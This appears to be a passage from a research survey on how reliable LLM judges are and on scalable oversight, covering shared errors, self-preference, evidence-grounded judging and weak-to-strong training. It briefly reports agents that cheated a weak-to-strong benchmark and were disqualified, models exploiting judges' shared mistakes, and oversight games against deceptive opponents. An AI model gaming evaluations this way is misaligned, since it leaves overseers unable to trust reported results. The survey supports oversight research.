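Some failures do not depend on the judge's ability. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the data processing inequality in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, a study of why people prefer some texts to others. Under this principle, compressing data cannot add information about a question.

For example, even the most capable judge cannot tell from the first section's phone call summary alone whether the landlord said March or May.

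A judge can also use information from its training. A stronger judge might have learned from its training that a local law delays all rent increases until May, which would be a good reason to reject a summary that puts an increase in March. For most private calls, training provides no such information, so a weaker judge with the transcript can outperform a stronger one without it.

### Do stronger models share more mistakes?

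Even with a complete prompt, a judge will approve a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake. Measuring how often models share mistakes requires care, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by both being right.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, allow for this with a measure called CAPA, which discounts chance agreement in the same way as Cohen's kappa. CAPA counts two models as disagreeing when they choose different wrong options. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its first choice.

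Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly and are always certain of their answers. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 1.3%, so they would agree by chance on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.28.

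Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade answers from 39 models without reference answers. The judges overrated models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But when the researchers used an answer key to mark a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%.

This favouritism was generally weaker in larger judges. After the researchers allowed for the judged models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and the judge's scores was 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.35 for the newer Llama 3.3 70B. In the Gemma 2 family, however, it was 0.65 for both the 9B and 27B judges.

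More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA, which measures this similarity, was higher in the more accurate groups. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It also found more overlap among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture.

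Neither study establishes why. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* raises the possibility that some wrong answers are closer to the truth, so more accurate models are more likely to choose them. A strong model may no longer make careless errors, so that only these more plausible ones remain. That would be harmless in a test score, but a judge that makes the same error still approves the wrong answer.

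Rao and Callison-Burch checked whether more expensive judges corrected Jev's mistakes. They took Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts from each of seven sets of human-rated texts, 84 in all. The three cheaper judges repeated Jev's wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. The more expensive judges repeated it 94.8% of the time. With a second low-cost judge, Perplexity's Decider, using more expensive judges helped a little more, reducing the repeat rate from 86.5% to 79.8%.

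Some of these shared errors may come from problems in the human ratings. When several people had rated a text that Jev got confidently wrong, they had usually disagreed about it. But the judges also shared errors on texts where the raters all agreed.

### Judges that grade their own answers

A judge's mistakes overlap most with those in its own answers, and it may also prefer its own style. A strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better, so researchers have to control for quality when they measure the style preference.

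In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all the answers from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. They showed each judge its own answer next to an equally good one, in both orders, and counted how often it chose its own both times.

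The baseline was how often the same judge chose a designated answer both times when other models had written the two answers. The bias is the rate at which a judge chose its own answer minus this baseline. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its bias was 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%, so its bias was −0.229. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had almost no bias.

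A judge with a bias near zero may still be unfair. Llama 3.2 3B almost never chose the same answer after the order changed, so both of its rates were 0.7%.

Yang and colleagues found no clear link between the quality of a model's answers and its bias. Of the thirteen models that could usually tell a much better answer from a worse one, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured others and three were close to neutral. DeepSeek-V3.2 was also more biased than the earlier DeepSeek-V3-0324 (0.226 compared with 0.024).

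These figures depend on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro being right about which answers are equally good. The correlation between their scores was only 0.66. Human experts checked cases chosen to be close, and agreed with 79.8% of the classifications of pairs as equal or unequal.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a more uniform bias in medicine. Eight recent models ranked one another's answers to medical questions along with their own, and every model favoured its own. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Judges whose answers ranked near the bottom did this too.

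The two studies measured different things, which may explain why Yang and colleagues found nine models with the opposite bias. The medical study compared each judge with other judges. If a model favours a certain treatment, it will recommend that treatment in its answer and approve of it as a judge, so its own answer rises in its ranking. Yang and colleagues compared how each judge treated its own answers with how it treated other models' answers of similar quality. The studies also used different models and questions.

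Changing a judge's instructions can reduce self-preference without replacing the judge. Yang and colleagues had each of four strongly biased models choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then picked the answer that won on most of these criteria. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first did not reliably help, and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

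### Why panels of judges add little

A developer might have several judges vote to offset one judge's bias towards its own mistakes. A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. The best three-judge panel that Laddha and colleagues found combined judges with accuracies of 89.6%, 89.5% and 88.8%. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 97% of the time. The panel reached 89.61%, only 0.06 percentage points above its best member.

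Researchers often express this loss as a number of effective judges. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, they provide as much independent evidence as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

judges. With no correlation this is k, and with perfect correlation it is 1.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.206 among ten judges that compared pairs of answers. That correlation implies that the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, even when they were unanimous. The shared errors persisted across model families, prompt styles and training runs.

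*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between judges, which made the nine judges worth only 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the items, or 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The judges were too quick to label a text as a contradiction, which accounted for 51% of the wrong labels on those items.

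Adding more judges with the same average correlation r would not solve the problem, because the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1/r as the panel grows. With a correlation of 0.391, a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent judges, and with 0.206, fewer than 4.9.

A cheaper arrangement is to have one judge handle most answers and pass the uncertain ones to another. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with Jev as the first judge and more expensive models as the second. Even when they chose the uncertainty threshold in hindsight, accuracy was never more than 1.7 points above that of the best single judge. The arrangement often reduced costs, but it did not correct Jev's confident mistakes, most of which the second judge would have repeated.

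### When an upgrade is worth paying for

A stronger judge is easiest to justify when the task is too hard for the current one. Elasky and colleagues' larger judge was clearly better at grading programs without help, and even the smaller gain with the simpler prompt could matter to a developer grading thousands of answers. A lower rate of false rejections helps most when most answers are right. Upgrading is also easy, since the developer only has to send the same prompts to another model.

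The case against relying on a stronger judge is that developers rarely upgrade the judge alone. The advances that produce a better judge also produce better models to grade, and Dorner and colleagues' limit applies again once the judged model is as good as the judge. The remaining errors are also harder to find. Comparing two judges can expose a weak judge's careless mistakes, but it won't expose a mistake that all strong models share, because the judges will confidently agree. In training, the judge would keep rewarding that mistake, and the model could learn to exploit it.

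Whether a stronger judge helps depends on the answers being checked, so a judge's results on an older model's answers are a poor guide to how it will do on a new model's. To find out, a developer can have experts label a sample of the new model's answers and compare the old and new judges against those labels. The sample has to include answers that both judges approved, because reviewing only their disagreements would miss the errors they share.

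## Does giving the judge evidence help more than making it stronger?

When a judge can find an error only by comparing the answer with a source, giving it that source usually helps more than switching to a more capable judge. In two studies that varied both, weaker judges with evidence did better than stronger judges without it. But judges make poor use of long sources, and an incomplete source can lead them to miss errors they would otherwise catch. A judge may also rely on what it learned in training instead of the evidence, and in that case a stronger judge can help.

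### The same judges with and without the source

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a study from the company Hosho, used answers that models had written from retrieved passages. People had marked the errors in these answers. In one case, a user wanted to know what building a second storey onto a home typically costs, and the model replied that its passages did not give this figure, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. The same judge found the error when its prompt included the passages.

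The main comparison used 250 answers with marked errors and 50 without errors. Three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.8) read every answer once alone and once with its passages, and quoted the text they considered wrong. The researchers scored the quotations with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a judge quotes most of the marked text and little else. In a second test, the judges decided whether documents supported 1,100 separate claims. The table gives the range across the three judges:

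| | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on marked errors | 0.185–0.217 | 0.336–0.476 |
| Share of text flagged in error-free answers | 73–80% | 25–57% |
| Balanced accuracy on separate claims (guessing = 0.5) | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |

Without the passages, Opus scored 0.217 on marked errors, 0.119 less than a mid-tier judge that had them. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini.

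Judges without the passages flagged most of the text even when it contained no errors. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala's judges, which also had nothing to check answers against, tended to approve too much instead. The prompt probably explains the difference, because the judges that flagged too much were given a list of error types to look for. On news summaries, too, the source mainly prevented false alarms. Giving Gemini the article cut the share of correct sentences it flagged from 80% to 31%, but it also found slightly fewer of the real errors.

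The number of extra errors the judge finds with the source is less certain. When a small model decided whether each complaint pointed to a marked error, the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91%. When overlapping words were enough to count as a match, the judge scored 95% without the source and 92% with it, because the judge had quoted so much of the text.

A judge may not need the whole source. When given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, Gemini found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, though false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint cut false alarms to 2.88.

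The judge did not have to be a large language model. One checker used a small model that only tests whether one statement follows from another. Given the source, it found 92.7% of the errors, compared with Gemini's 91.5%, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But it treated paraphrases as unsupported, so it performed close to chance on summaries.

### Where the source helped less

Giving Gemini the source raised its balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. The researchers suspect that the judge could not make use of such a long text. When it had to restate the source first, its accuracy on the summaries fell to 0.665. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) also found that fact-checking accuracy falls as the input gets longer and depends on where the evidence appears in the prompt.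 For translations out of English, the share of errors found fell by 7 to 11 points when the original text was supplied.

The evidence about stronger judges is also limited. Without the source, the three judges' balanced accuracies differed by at most 0.022. The researchers call this a plateau over a narrow range and caution that it does not rule out better results from a more capable judge. Two of the three judges were similarly capable, and the researchers dropped a fourth because of its cost.

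Having the evidence did not guarantee useful feedback either. In another experiment, models revised their answers in response to a judge's complaints, and a program checked the results. One task was to follow instructions with requirements such as a word limit. The original answers met 84% of the requirements. When the judge had seen only the answers, the revised versions met 70%, because the revisions fixed 90 unmet requirements but broke 331 that had been met. Revisions were nearly as harmful when the judge also saw the user's request, but not the requirements.

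With the full instructions, the judge's complaints raised the figure to 88%, but simply telling the model to revise raised it to 87%. On school arithmetic, even though Gemini had seen the problems, its complaints lowered the share of correct solutions from 88% to 86%, a change within the margin of error. Claude Haiku's complaints raised the share by about 6 points.

### Judges that look things up

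Often the judge isn't given a source, so it has to look for evidence. Findeis and colleagues built a system that chooses between two answers using three tools, one that searches the web and two that run code to check programs or mathematics. A language model first goes through set questions about each answer, such as whether it contains arithmetic worth checking, and its replies determine which tools run. The search tool splits an answer into claims and looks each one up, while the tool for checking programs can write and run its own tests. A model then reads the results and picks the better answer. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary judge decides.

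On long factual answers with planted errors, GPT-4o with a very short prompt picked the better answer 63% of the time without tools and 81% with them. But with a longer prompt that included an instruction to write its own answer first, it reached 78% without tools, and tools added only 2 points.

Tools helped most with competition programming. Without them, judges chose the correct program 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 had written the faulty programs, and the judges may have preferred its style. With the longer prompt, tools raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 38% to 72%. They raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, from 31% to 71%, so it beat GPT-4o without tools.

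Results in mathematics were mixed. On 116 school problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, less often than judges given just the longer prompt. On another set of 483 problems, adding tools to the longer prompt raised the score from 88% to 93%.

Tools made judges up to 9 points less accurate on simple programming tasks, where they were already right more than 97% of the time. Findeis and colleagues suggest that running the code added noise. On general chat and safety questions, the losses were under 2 points. The researchers examined 30 of the system's mistakes on these questions and found that it had picked the wrong tool in 9. For example, it fact-checked the replies to a dangerous request and preferred the more accurate one to a refusal. In 18 of the mistakes, the judge was wrong with or without tools. Giving GPT-4o search and code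 tools without the selection steps brought no notable gain, and its verdicts were often in a format the software could not read.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, provide a more direct comparison of search and size. Their judges marked short factual answers as true or false, first from memory and then with the top three web results in the prompt. These are the percentages of correct verdicts for two Qwen3 judges grading answers by Qwen3-8B:

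| Question set | 4B judge | 14B judge | 4B judge with search | 14B judge with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 68 | 78 | 79 | 86 |
| Natural Questions | 52 | 61 | 71 | 77 |
| PopQA | 47 | 65 | 84 | 88 |
| HotpotQA | 54 | 67 | 69 | 78 |

On all four sets, search helped the small judge more than switching to the larger judge would have, though on TriviaQA and HotpotQA the difference was only one or two points. The same was true for answers by Llama 3.1 70B. The questions are short and have published answers, which favours search, and the larger judge is still a small model by current standards.

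### Letting the judge decline to grade

Even with search, the 14-billion-parameter judge was wrong on 12% to 23% of these answers. Badshah and colleagues therefore let a judge withhold its verdict when it is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the verdict. If the judge gives "true" a probability of p, the entropy is

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is 0.69 when p is 50% and 0.06 when p is 99%. Each answer goes through up to three steps:

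1. The judge grades the answer from memory. If the entropy is no higher than a first threshold, the verdict counts.
2. Otherwise, a program searches the web for the question and the judge grades the answer again with the results. This verdict counts if its entropy is no higher than a second threshold.
3. If the judge is still too uncertain, it abstains and leaves the answer for a person.

The researchers set the thresholds using 1,000 labelled answers. For each pair of thresholds, they counted the verdicts the judge would have issued and how many were wrong, and calculated how high the true error rate could plausibly be. Suppose a pair produces 61 verdicts, of which 2 are wrong. The observed error rate is 3.3%, but if the true rate were 10%, two or fewer errors would occur 4.9% of the time. The researchers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 10%. Among the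 pairs whose highest plausible error rate was within the chosen limit, they picked the one that let the judge grade the most answers.

The guarantee, which has 95% confidence, is that the share of wrong verdicts among those issued stays within the limit. It holds only if future answers are like the labelled ones. The thresholds need to be set again for a new judge, judged model or type of question, or after a marked change in the quality of the search results. When the researchers repeated the searches for two of the question sets about three months later, many of the pages had changed, but the error rates stayed within the limits.

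The guarantee also assumes that the thresholds were fixed in advance. In practice, the researchers tried a very large number of pairs, and one of them could pass by luck. A stricter version corrects for this, at the cost of leaving more answers ungraded. These are the percentages of answers graded when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers:

| Question set | 20% limit, memory only | 20% limit, with search | 20% limit, with search, strict | 10% limit, with search | 10% limit, with search, strict |
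|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59 | 100 | 93 | 63 | 1 |
| Natural Questions | 7 | 82 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| PopQA | 3 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 0 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 74 | 30 | 4 | 0 |

Search lets the judge grade many more answers at a 20% error limit, but almost none at a 10% limit with the strict guarantee. The correction used for that guarantee is more cautious than necessary, and average error rates in the experiments stayed within the limits without it. At a 5% limit, no judge using entropy graded more than 21% of any set, even without the correction. Replacing entropy with a score trained to predict wrong verdicts let Qwen3-8B grade 71% of PopQA at that limit, but at most 2% of any other set.

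The guarantee is weaker than it sounds for two reasons. First, it limits disagreement with labels that another small model produced by comparing answers with references, and those labels may contain mistakes. Second, the limit applies to all verdicts together, so if 95% of answers are correct, a judge that confidently approves everything stays within a 10% limit without catching any errors.

### Judges that overrule their evidence

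A judge with evidence in its prompt may still decide from memory. *Judging Against the Reference* replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones, and many of the 13 judges it tested still relied on memory. In a question about the best goalkeeper, it replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. The judges only had to decide whether an answer agreed with the reference, so they should have accepted "Joyce John II" and rejected "Buffon".

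On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy as a judge fell from 96% to 36%, and GPT-4o's fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The drop was largest when both the answer and the reference contained the replacement, so judges were rejecting answers that matched the reference. More plausible replacements reduced accuracy less, by 22 points for GPT-4o on the same questions.

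Several results suggest that accuracy fell because of the judges' own knowledge. It hardly fell when the replacement was a wrong answer that the judge already believed. It fell more when the replacement was a famous person than an obscure one, and less for facts that change quickly, which judges are probably less certain about. Instructing GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced its drop in accuracy on the science questions from 49 to 34 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.

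Some stronger judges follow their evidence much better, although the paper concludes that the problem persists in more capable models. Larger models within a family were no more reliable, but GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any question set. A version of Qwen3 30B trained to reason at length lost 14 points on the science questions, compared with 49 for the ordinary version.

Ordinary accuracy tests can hide a judge's reliance on memory instead of evidence, because its memory is often right. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) removed the supporting evidence from fact-checking prompts and found that models often kept the same verdict. Such a model could score well on familiar facts and still miss a change reported in the document it is given.

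### Wrong, incomplete and missing sources

Judges can also trust a source too much. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice that an answer cites an outdated internet standard. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old standard and its replacement. In some runs they also saw a line from a record of replacements, but the researchers had deleted half of the replacements from it, so it listed some outdated standards as still in force. These are the numbers of errors caught, out of the 24 affected by the deletions:

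| Judge | Texts only | Texts and incomplete record | The same, with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

With a complete record, every judge caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations, but a simple lookup would have done the same. The incomplete record made even the strongest judges miss errors they could see in the texts. With the warning, three of the judges caught most of these errors again, but it also led to false alarms about standards that a newer document had updated without replacing.

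Giving a judge irrelevant evidence can be worse than giving it none. When *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* gave a judge passages belonging to a different answer, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The right passages reduced them to 7.5. In *CaseFacts* (2026), a test of legal fact-checking, a model with unrestricted web search scored lower than the same model without it, partly because the search returned barely relevant cases. The scoring also penalised any case outside a fixed list, so the result may exaggerate the harm.

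More searching does not always help. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, traced the evidence for 293 claims from search to final verdict, using a 9-billion-parameter model and starting with small collections in which the evidence was easy to find. The system wrongly reported "not enough information" for 34 claims, although the prompt contained complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge declined to decide in 15 of those 33 cases, and automatic checks overturned its verdict in the other 18. More elaborate search methods used two to nine times as many model calls without consistently improving the results.

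When Pavlíček and colleagues switched to the full collections, including some 20 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and the elaborate methods did not recover the loss.

For some claims, the judge cannot find any evidence. A web search will not find the transcript of the tenant's phone call from the first section, and a new laboratory result may have no independent source yet. The judge should abstain in such cases, but fact-checking systems are poor at recognising them. Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system in one recent competition scored above 0.1 on claims with too little evidence or on claims with conflicting evidence.

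Giving the judge evidence takes less work when the evidence is already available. Adding an existing transcript to the prompt only gives the judge more to read, and a few relevant sentences may be enough. Searching for evidence adds work with every claim, which made Huang and colleagues' checker expensive to use on long reports. A stronger judge can reduce this work because it needs to look up less. Under Badshah and colleagues' 20% limit, the 14-billion-parameter judge judged 45% of the TriviaQA answers without searching, compared with 9% for the 4-billion-parameter judge.

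## How does scalable oversight research describe the problem of weak supervisors?

Developers can give a judge evidence or replace it with a stronger one, but they still need a way to tell whether the grades have improved. This is hardest when the supervised system is better at the task than its supervisor, which is the problem scalable oversight research studies. Researchers have tried helping the supervisor reach better verdicts, and training strong models to learn from a weak supervisor without copying its errors. Both approaches have worked in experiments, though the gains from weak labels often shrink or disappear on new data. A stronger AI judge does not remove the problem, because someone still has to establish whether that judge is reliable.

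### Stretching a limited supervisor

People usually trace the term "scalable oversight" to a 2016 paper on AI safety by Dario Amodei and colleagues, where it mainly concerned supervision that is too expensive to give often. Suppose a model answers 10,000 customer emails a day and the staff have time to read 50. They can judge any answer they read, but they need to learn as much as possible from a few verdicts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a harder problem, supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Reading more emails would not help staff who can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

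Three proposals from 2018 try to make such a supervisor more capable. In one of them, iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, has a model answer them and combines the answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, so it can help with harder questions in the next round. Someone who can't judge whether a town should replace its bridge might still be able to check separate estimates of repair costs, traffic and rust.

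Splitting a problem into pieces works only if the pieces are easier to judge and the judgments can be combined. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. The hope is that the judge can recognise a flaw more easily once an opponent has pointed it out. In recursive reward modelling, people train a model to help them evaluate answers, use its help to supervise a more capable model, and repeat the process.

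Burns, Izmailov and colleagues point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that scalable oversight methods usually rely on tasks that can be divided or answers that are easier to check than to produce.

### Testing non-experts where experts know the answer

Proposals like these are hard to test because, if nobody can tell whether the answers are right, nobody knows whether the method worked. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) suggested choosing a model whose ability lies between that of two groups of people, an arrangement she called sandwiching. The less capable group supervises the model, and the aim is to reach the judgments the more capable group would have made.

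Cotra's main example was health advice from GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. It had been trained on a huge amount of text about illnesses and remedies, but when someone asked it for advice, it tended to imitate a random internet user. People without medical training would have to get the best advice the model could give. Doctors would take no part in the training and only grade the result.

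Bowman and colleagues add that the non-experts should decide when they have succeeded, and the experts should check only after that. The test therefore also measures whether supervisors know when to trust their own method.

One reader of Cotra's proposal doubted it would lead to a solution. He compared the problem to that of a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The lawyer knows the law and the owner knows what the business needs, but an owner who was also a lawyer would usually get a better contract. He argued that people have faced this problem for centuries without solving it. In response to a similar doubt, Cotra agreed that new ideas might be necessary but argued that attempts at sandwiching could help produce them.

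Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with a 52-billion-parameter chat model and two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY asks about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and the participants had five minutes. The time limit turned competent readers into non-experts. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 without it. These are the percentages of correct answers:

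| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Several people with model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model did better than people alone or the model alone. On QuALITY, participants asked the model for quotations and then looked them up in the story. On MMLU, they asked about each option in a new conversation to spot inconsistencies.

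The experiment was small, with four people per task. The researchers had excluded a fifth person from each task who did so well alone (84% and 89%) that they hardly counted as a non-expert. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which showed them which tactics worked. A real supervisor of a more capable system would not have this feedback.

The participants also did not reliably know when they were right. On MMLU, the model's help raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%, slightly above their accuracy. On the 84 questions where the weighted vote gave 99% confidence, its answer was right only 81% of the time.

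### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, took a different approach. They left the supervisor as it was and tested whether a stronger model could learn to do better than the labels it received. Small models stood in for human supervisors:

1. Train a small model on correct labels for a task, then have it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
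2. Train a large model, the student, on those labels alone.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to show how well it could have done.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the weak supervisor and this ceiling that the student makes up:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 12 / 20, or 0.6. A student as accurate as its supervisor scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0. The same calculation works for other methods. On MMLU, Bowman and colleagues' assisted participants closed (75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2), or 55%, of the gap between unaided people and experts.

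A student model might do better than the labels it is trained on because it has already learned much of what the task requires. Suppose a weak supervisor sorts product reviews into positive and negative and mislabels a tenth of them at random. The simplest rule that fits most of its labels is the correct one, and a large model can already recognize positive reviews fairly well. But if the supervisor mislabels every sarcastic review, the student can learn that error too.

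Burns and colleagues supervised models from the GPT-4 family with much smaller ones. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. Predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer is the closest of the three tasks to what an AI judge does, and on it students usually recovered only about 10%.

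The students did copy some errors. With unlimited weak labels, a student would eventually reproduce them exactly, mistakes included, and its PGR would be zero. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, students predicting preferences often improved at first and then got worse during their first pass through the training examples. However, larger students repeated fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did.

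The researchers reduced copying by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when those predictions contradicted the labels. On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method did not help on every task.

### Do the gains carry over to new data?

Later studies found worse results when they tested students on data that differed from their training examples. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), students did worse than their weak supervisors on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

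Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, found a similar weakness in preference models. They trained 8-billion-parameter students on labels from models with one or two billion parameters. The students often came close to the ceiling on new examples from the same dataset, but were unreliable on other datasets that covered the same trait, such as helpfulness. One student had a PGR of 1,537.5% on the dataset it was trained on and a slightly negative score for transfer to another.

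A PGR that high means the supervisor and the ceiling were almost equally accurate. If they score 80.0% and 80.1%, a student that scores 81.5% has a PGR of 1,500%, although it is only 1.5 points better than the supervisor. PGR is informative only when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is substantial.

Le and colleagues improved transfer by penalising students whose internal representations moved too far from those of the original model. This method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student trained this way was still 2.61 points less accurate than its supervisor on a new dataset.

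Researchers have also not settled how far apart supervisor and student can be. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when the two are similar in size. Burns and colleagues found that the performance gap recovered (PGR) rose with the student's size on language tasks but fell in chess.

The highest scores so far come from methods that AI agents devised. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) used a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor to train a 4-billion-parameter student to predict which chatbot reply people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97.

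According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an account of the same study, the agents' best method also reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best method worked on mathematics but made coding results worse.

One successful method estimates where the supervisor is likely to be wrong, partly by comparing its labels with the strong model's own leanings, and trains the student on the corrected labels. It had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, but on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 the improvement was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The leanings the researchers measured in the larger model were too weak to correct the labels.

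The agents also had help that a real weak supervisor would lack. They never saw the correct labels, but they could submit unlimited attempts and receive a PGR for each, which requires correct labels to calculate. Some also cheated. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and told the student to choose it and ignore the supervisor. The researchers disqualified such entries.

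### When each generation supervises the next

"Weak" means weak relative to the model being supervised, so a good judge becomes weak when a better model arrives. A developer can replace it with a stronger judge, but someone must then show that the new judge is reliable on the questions that neither people nor the old judge could settle. Tests on easier questions provide some evidence, but Le and colleagues found that success on familiar data can be a poor predictor of success elsewhere.

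One proposed answer is a chain in which people supervise a model slightly more capable than themselves, that model supervises a slightly better one, and so on. This appeals because no supervisor has to deal with a large difference in ability. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use the previous generation of models to judge the next, which would produce such a chain.

Burns and colleagues tried placing two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the final student. This clearly helped in chess, where large gaps between supervisor and student had been the problem, but it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in predicting people's preferences.

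Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a chain would succeed. They had models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. In one, the overseer looks for a fault that the opponent has hidden in a program. From the results they estimated how skill at each role rises with general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. A 400-point lead in these ratings means winning about 91% of comparisons.

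In their model of a chain, every overseer has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose a task favours the overseer so much that it wins half the time against an opponent rated 400 points higher, and the whole chain has to cover 800 points. The same rating formula gives the overseer a 9% chance in one step. With two steps of 400 points the chance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, and with four steps of 200 it is 33%. With eight steps it falls to 27%, because there are more chances to fail. If the task favours neither side, extra steps do not help.

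Engels and colleagues estimated success rates of 9.4% to 13.5% in three of the games for a total difference of 400 points, even with the best number of steps. The rate for debate was 51.7%, but a judge guessing between two sides would be right half the time. The researchers assumed that skill keeps rising in a straight line with general ability and that the steps are independent. They also told the opposing models to deceive, and models that learned deception in training might behave differently.

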